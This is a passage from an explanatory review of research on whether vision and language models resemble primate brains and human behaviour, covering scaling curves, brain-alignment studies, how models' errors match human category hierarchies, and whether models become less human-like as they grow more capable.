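Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, separated some of the causes by training over 600 networks. Convolutional networks, whose design builds in some assumptions about images, matched the recordings fairly well even before training. Transformers needed much more data to reach a similar level, but the designs converged as the data increased. The kind of data still mattered. Networks trained only on pictures of places did worse than those trained on a wide range of objects,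 and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

Their fitted curve for the match with neurons levels off at 0.48 out of 1. The curve for behaviour, which compares the objects that networks and primates confuse, approaches 1, but very slowly:

$$S = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06},$$

where $C$ measures the computation used in training. Halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation, so the prediction of a perfect match is a very long extrapolation.

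Language models and human brains also process speech in a similar order, according to *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025). Later layers correspond to later stages of the brain's response, but only in trained models. Models that read a sentence in both directions matched the brain's activity about as well overall but matched its order much less well, so two systems can evidently share information without sharing the steps that produce it.

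*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their ability to predict text. These models did worse on tests of grammar and meaning than closely matched models. This suggests that what language models share with the brain is useful for language, though the training may have removed other useful information too. Agreement between language models and brains is also weaker evidence about the world than the results for vision models and monkeys, because people wrote the language models' training text.

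### Do errors follow human categories?

A model's mistakes can also reveal which things it treats as similar. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares these similarities with an existing human hierarchy. Suppose a network gives a picture a 60 per cent chance of being an oak, 20 per cent of being a maple and 20 per cent of being a pine. Its uncertainty about the kind of tree is about 1.4 bits, but it has no uncertainty that the picture shows a tree, because the three probabilities add up to 100 per cent. If the same percentages were spread over an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, moving up a level in the hierarchy wouldn't reduce the uncertainty.

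One study tested a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, which its dataset groups into 20 broader ones. The network was confident of a single broad group in only 18 per cent of its mistakes. In about half, its uncertainty was spread across at least four unrelated concepts. Pictures of people were an exception, since grouping babies, boys, girls, men and women as "people" removed 74 per cent of the network's uncertainty about them.

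This tests whether a network is human-like, which isn't the same as whether its concepts are natural. For one picture, the network divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin. The human hierarchy follows biology and puts sharks in a different group from the other two, but all three look alike in a picture 32 pixels wide. The hierarchy is also partly arbitrary. For example, it has two groups of vehicles only because every group had to have five members. A poor score could therefore mean that the network missed real structure, that the pictures didn't show it, or that the hierarchy was wrong.

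### Do models become less human-like as they improve?

Olah guessed that concepts become clearer as models approach human ability and more alien as they surpass it. In the online discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he says he drew this idea as a curve for a talk in about 2017 and meant it as a vague intuition. He had noticed that some larger image networks were easier to understand than smaller ones, but thought that overfitting, superposition or something specific to vision might explain it. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the curve applies to language, because very small language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

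Researchers have since found that how well models match human data can rise and then fall. For language, they use surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability. People read high-surprisal words more slowly. Models get better at predicting reading times until they have been trained on about 2 billion words and word fragments, then get worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) compared ten sizes of the language model Pythia with eye movements from 470 readers. The fit was generally best at the stage of training when the models' predictions most resembled predictions based on simple counts of how often words occur and which words follow which.

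One proposed explanation for the later decline is that readers usually move on from a word in under a quarter of a second, before they have fully worked out what the preceding text means. If so, the decline shows that capable models use more context than a reader has time for, and is weak evidence about whether their concepts have become alien. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) discusses another explanation, that large models predict rare words better than people can. It also reports that the decline persists when the models haven't seen the test passages in training.

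The decline may also depend on which layer researchers read predictions from. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) finds that predictions from the middle layers of large models fit human data at least as well as those of smaller models. *The Depth of a Prediction* points out that this analysis chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data, which makes a good result easier to get.

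*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that the best match between vision networks and monkey neurons improved until networks classified about 70 per cent of a standard set of photographs correctly, then declined. It also reports a similar reversal in the match between the parts of an image that networks rely on and the parts that people mark as important. A 2023 network that classified the photographs better than people did was no better at predicting the neurons than a small network from 2019.

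Other studies did not find this decline. In Gokce and Schrimpf's networks, the match with brains levelled off, and *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that it keeps rising with performance, by smaller and smaller amounts. Linsley and colleagues compared mostly ready-made networks, which differ in many ways besides accuracy. Among the more accurate ones, they found no design choice that explained how well a network matched the neurons. They could also make networks more human-like by training them to rely on the parts of images that people mark, so high accuracy doesn't make the divergence unavoidable.

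Even a real decline would have more than one possible explanation. Some of the accurate networks relied on backgrounds and watermarks, which are features of a photograph collection, like the fingers holding fish. Others may use real visual structure that people overlook. Researchers could tell these cases apart by testing the networks on images from new sources, with different backgrounds and no watermarks. Features that stop working on the new images are specific to the original collection. If a network does better than people on the new images and still relies on features that people don't use, those features are candidates for natural concepts that people don't yet have.
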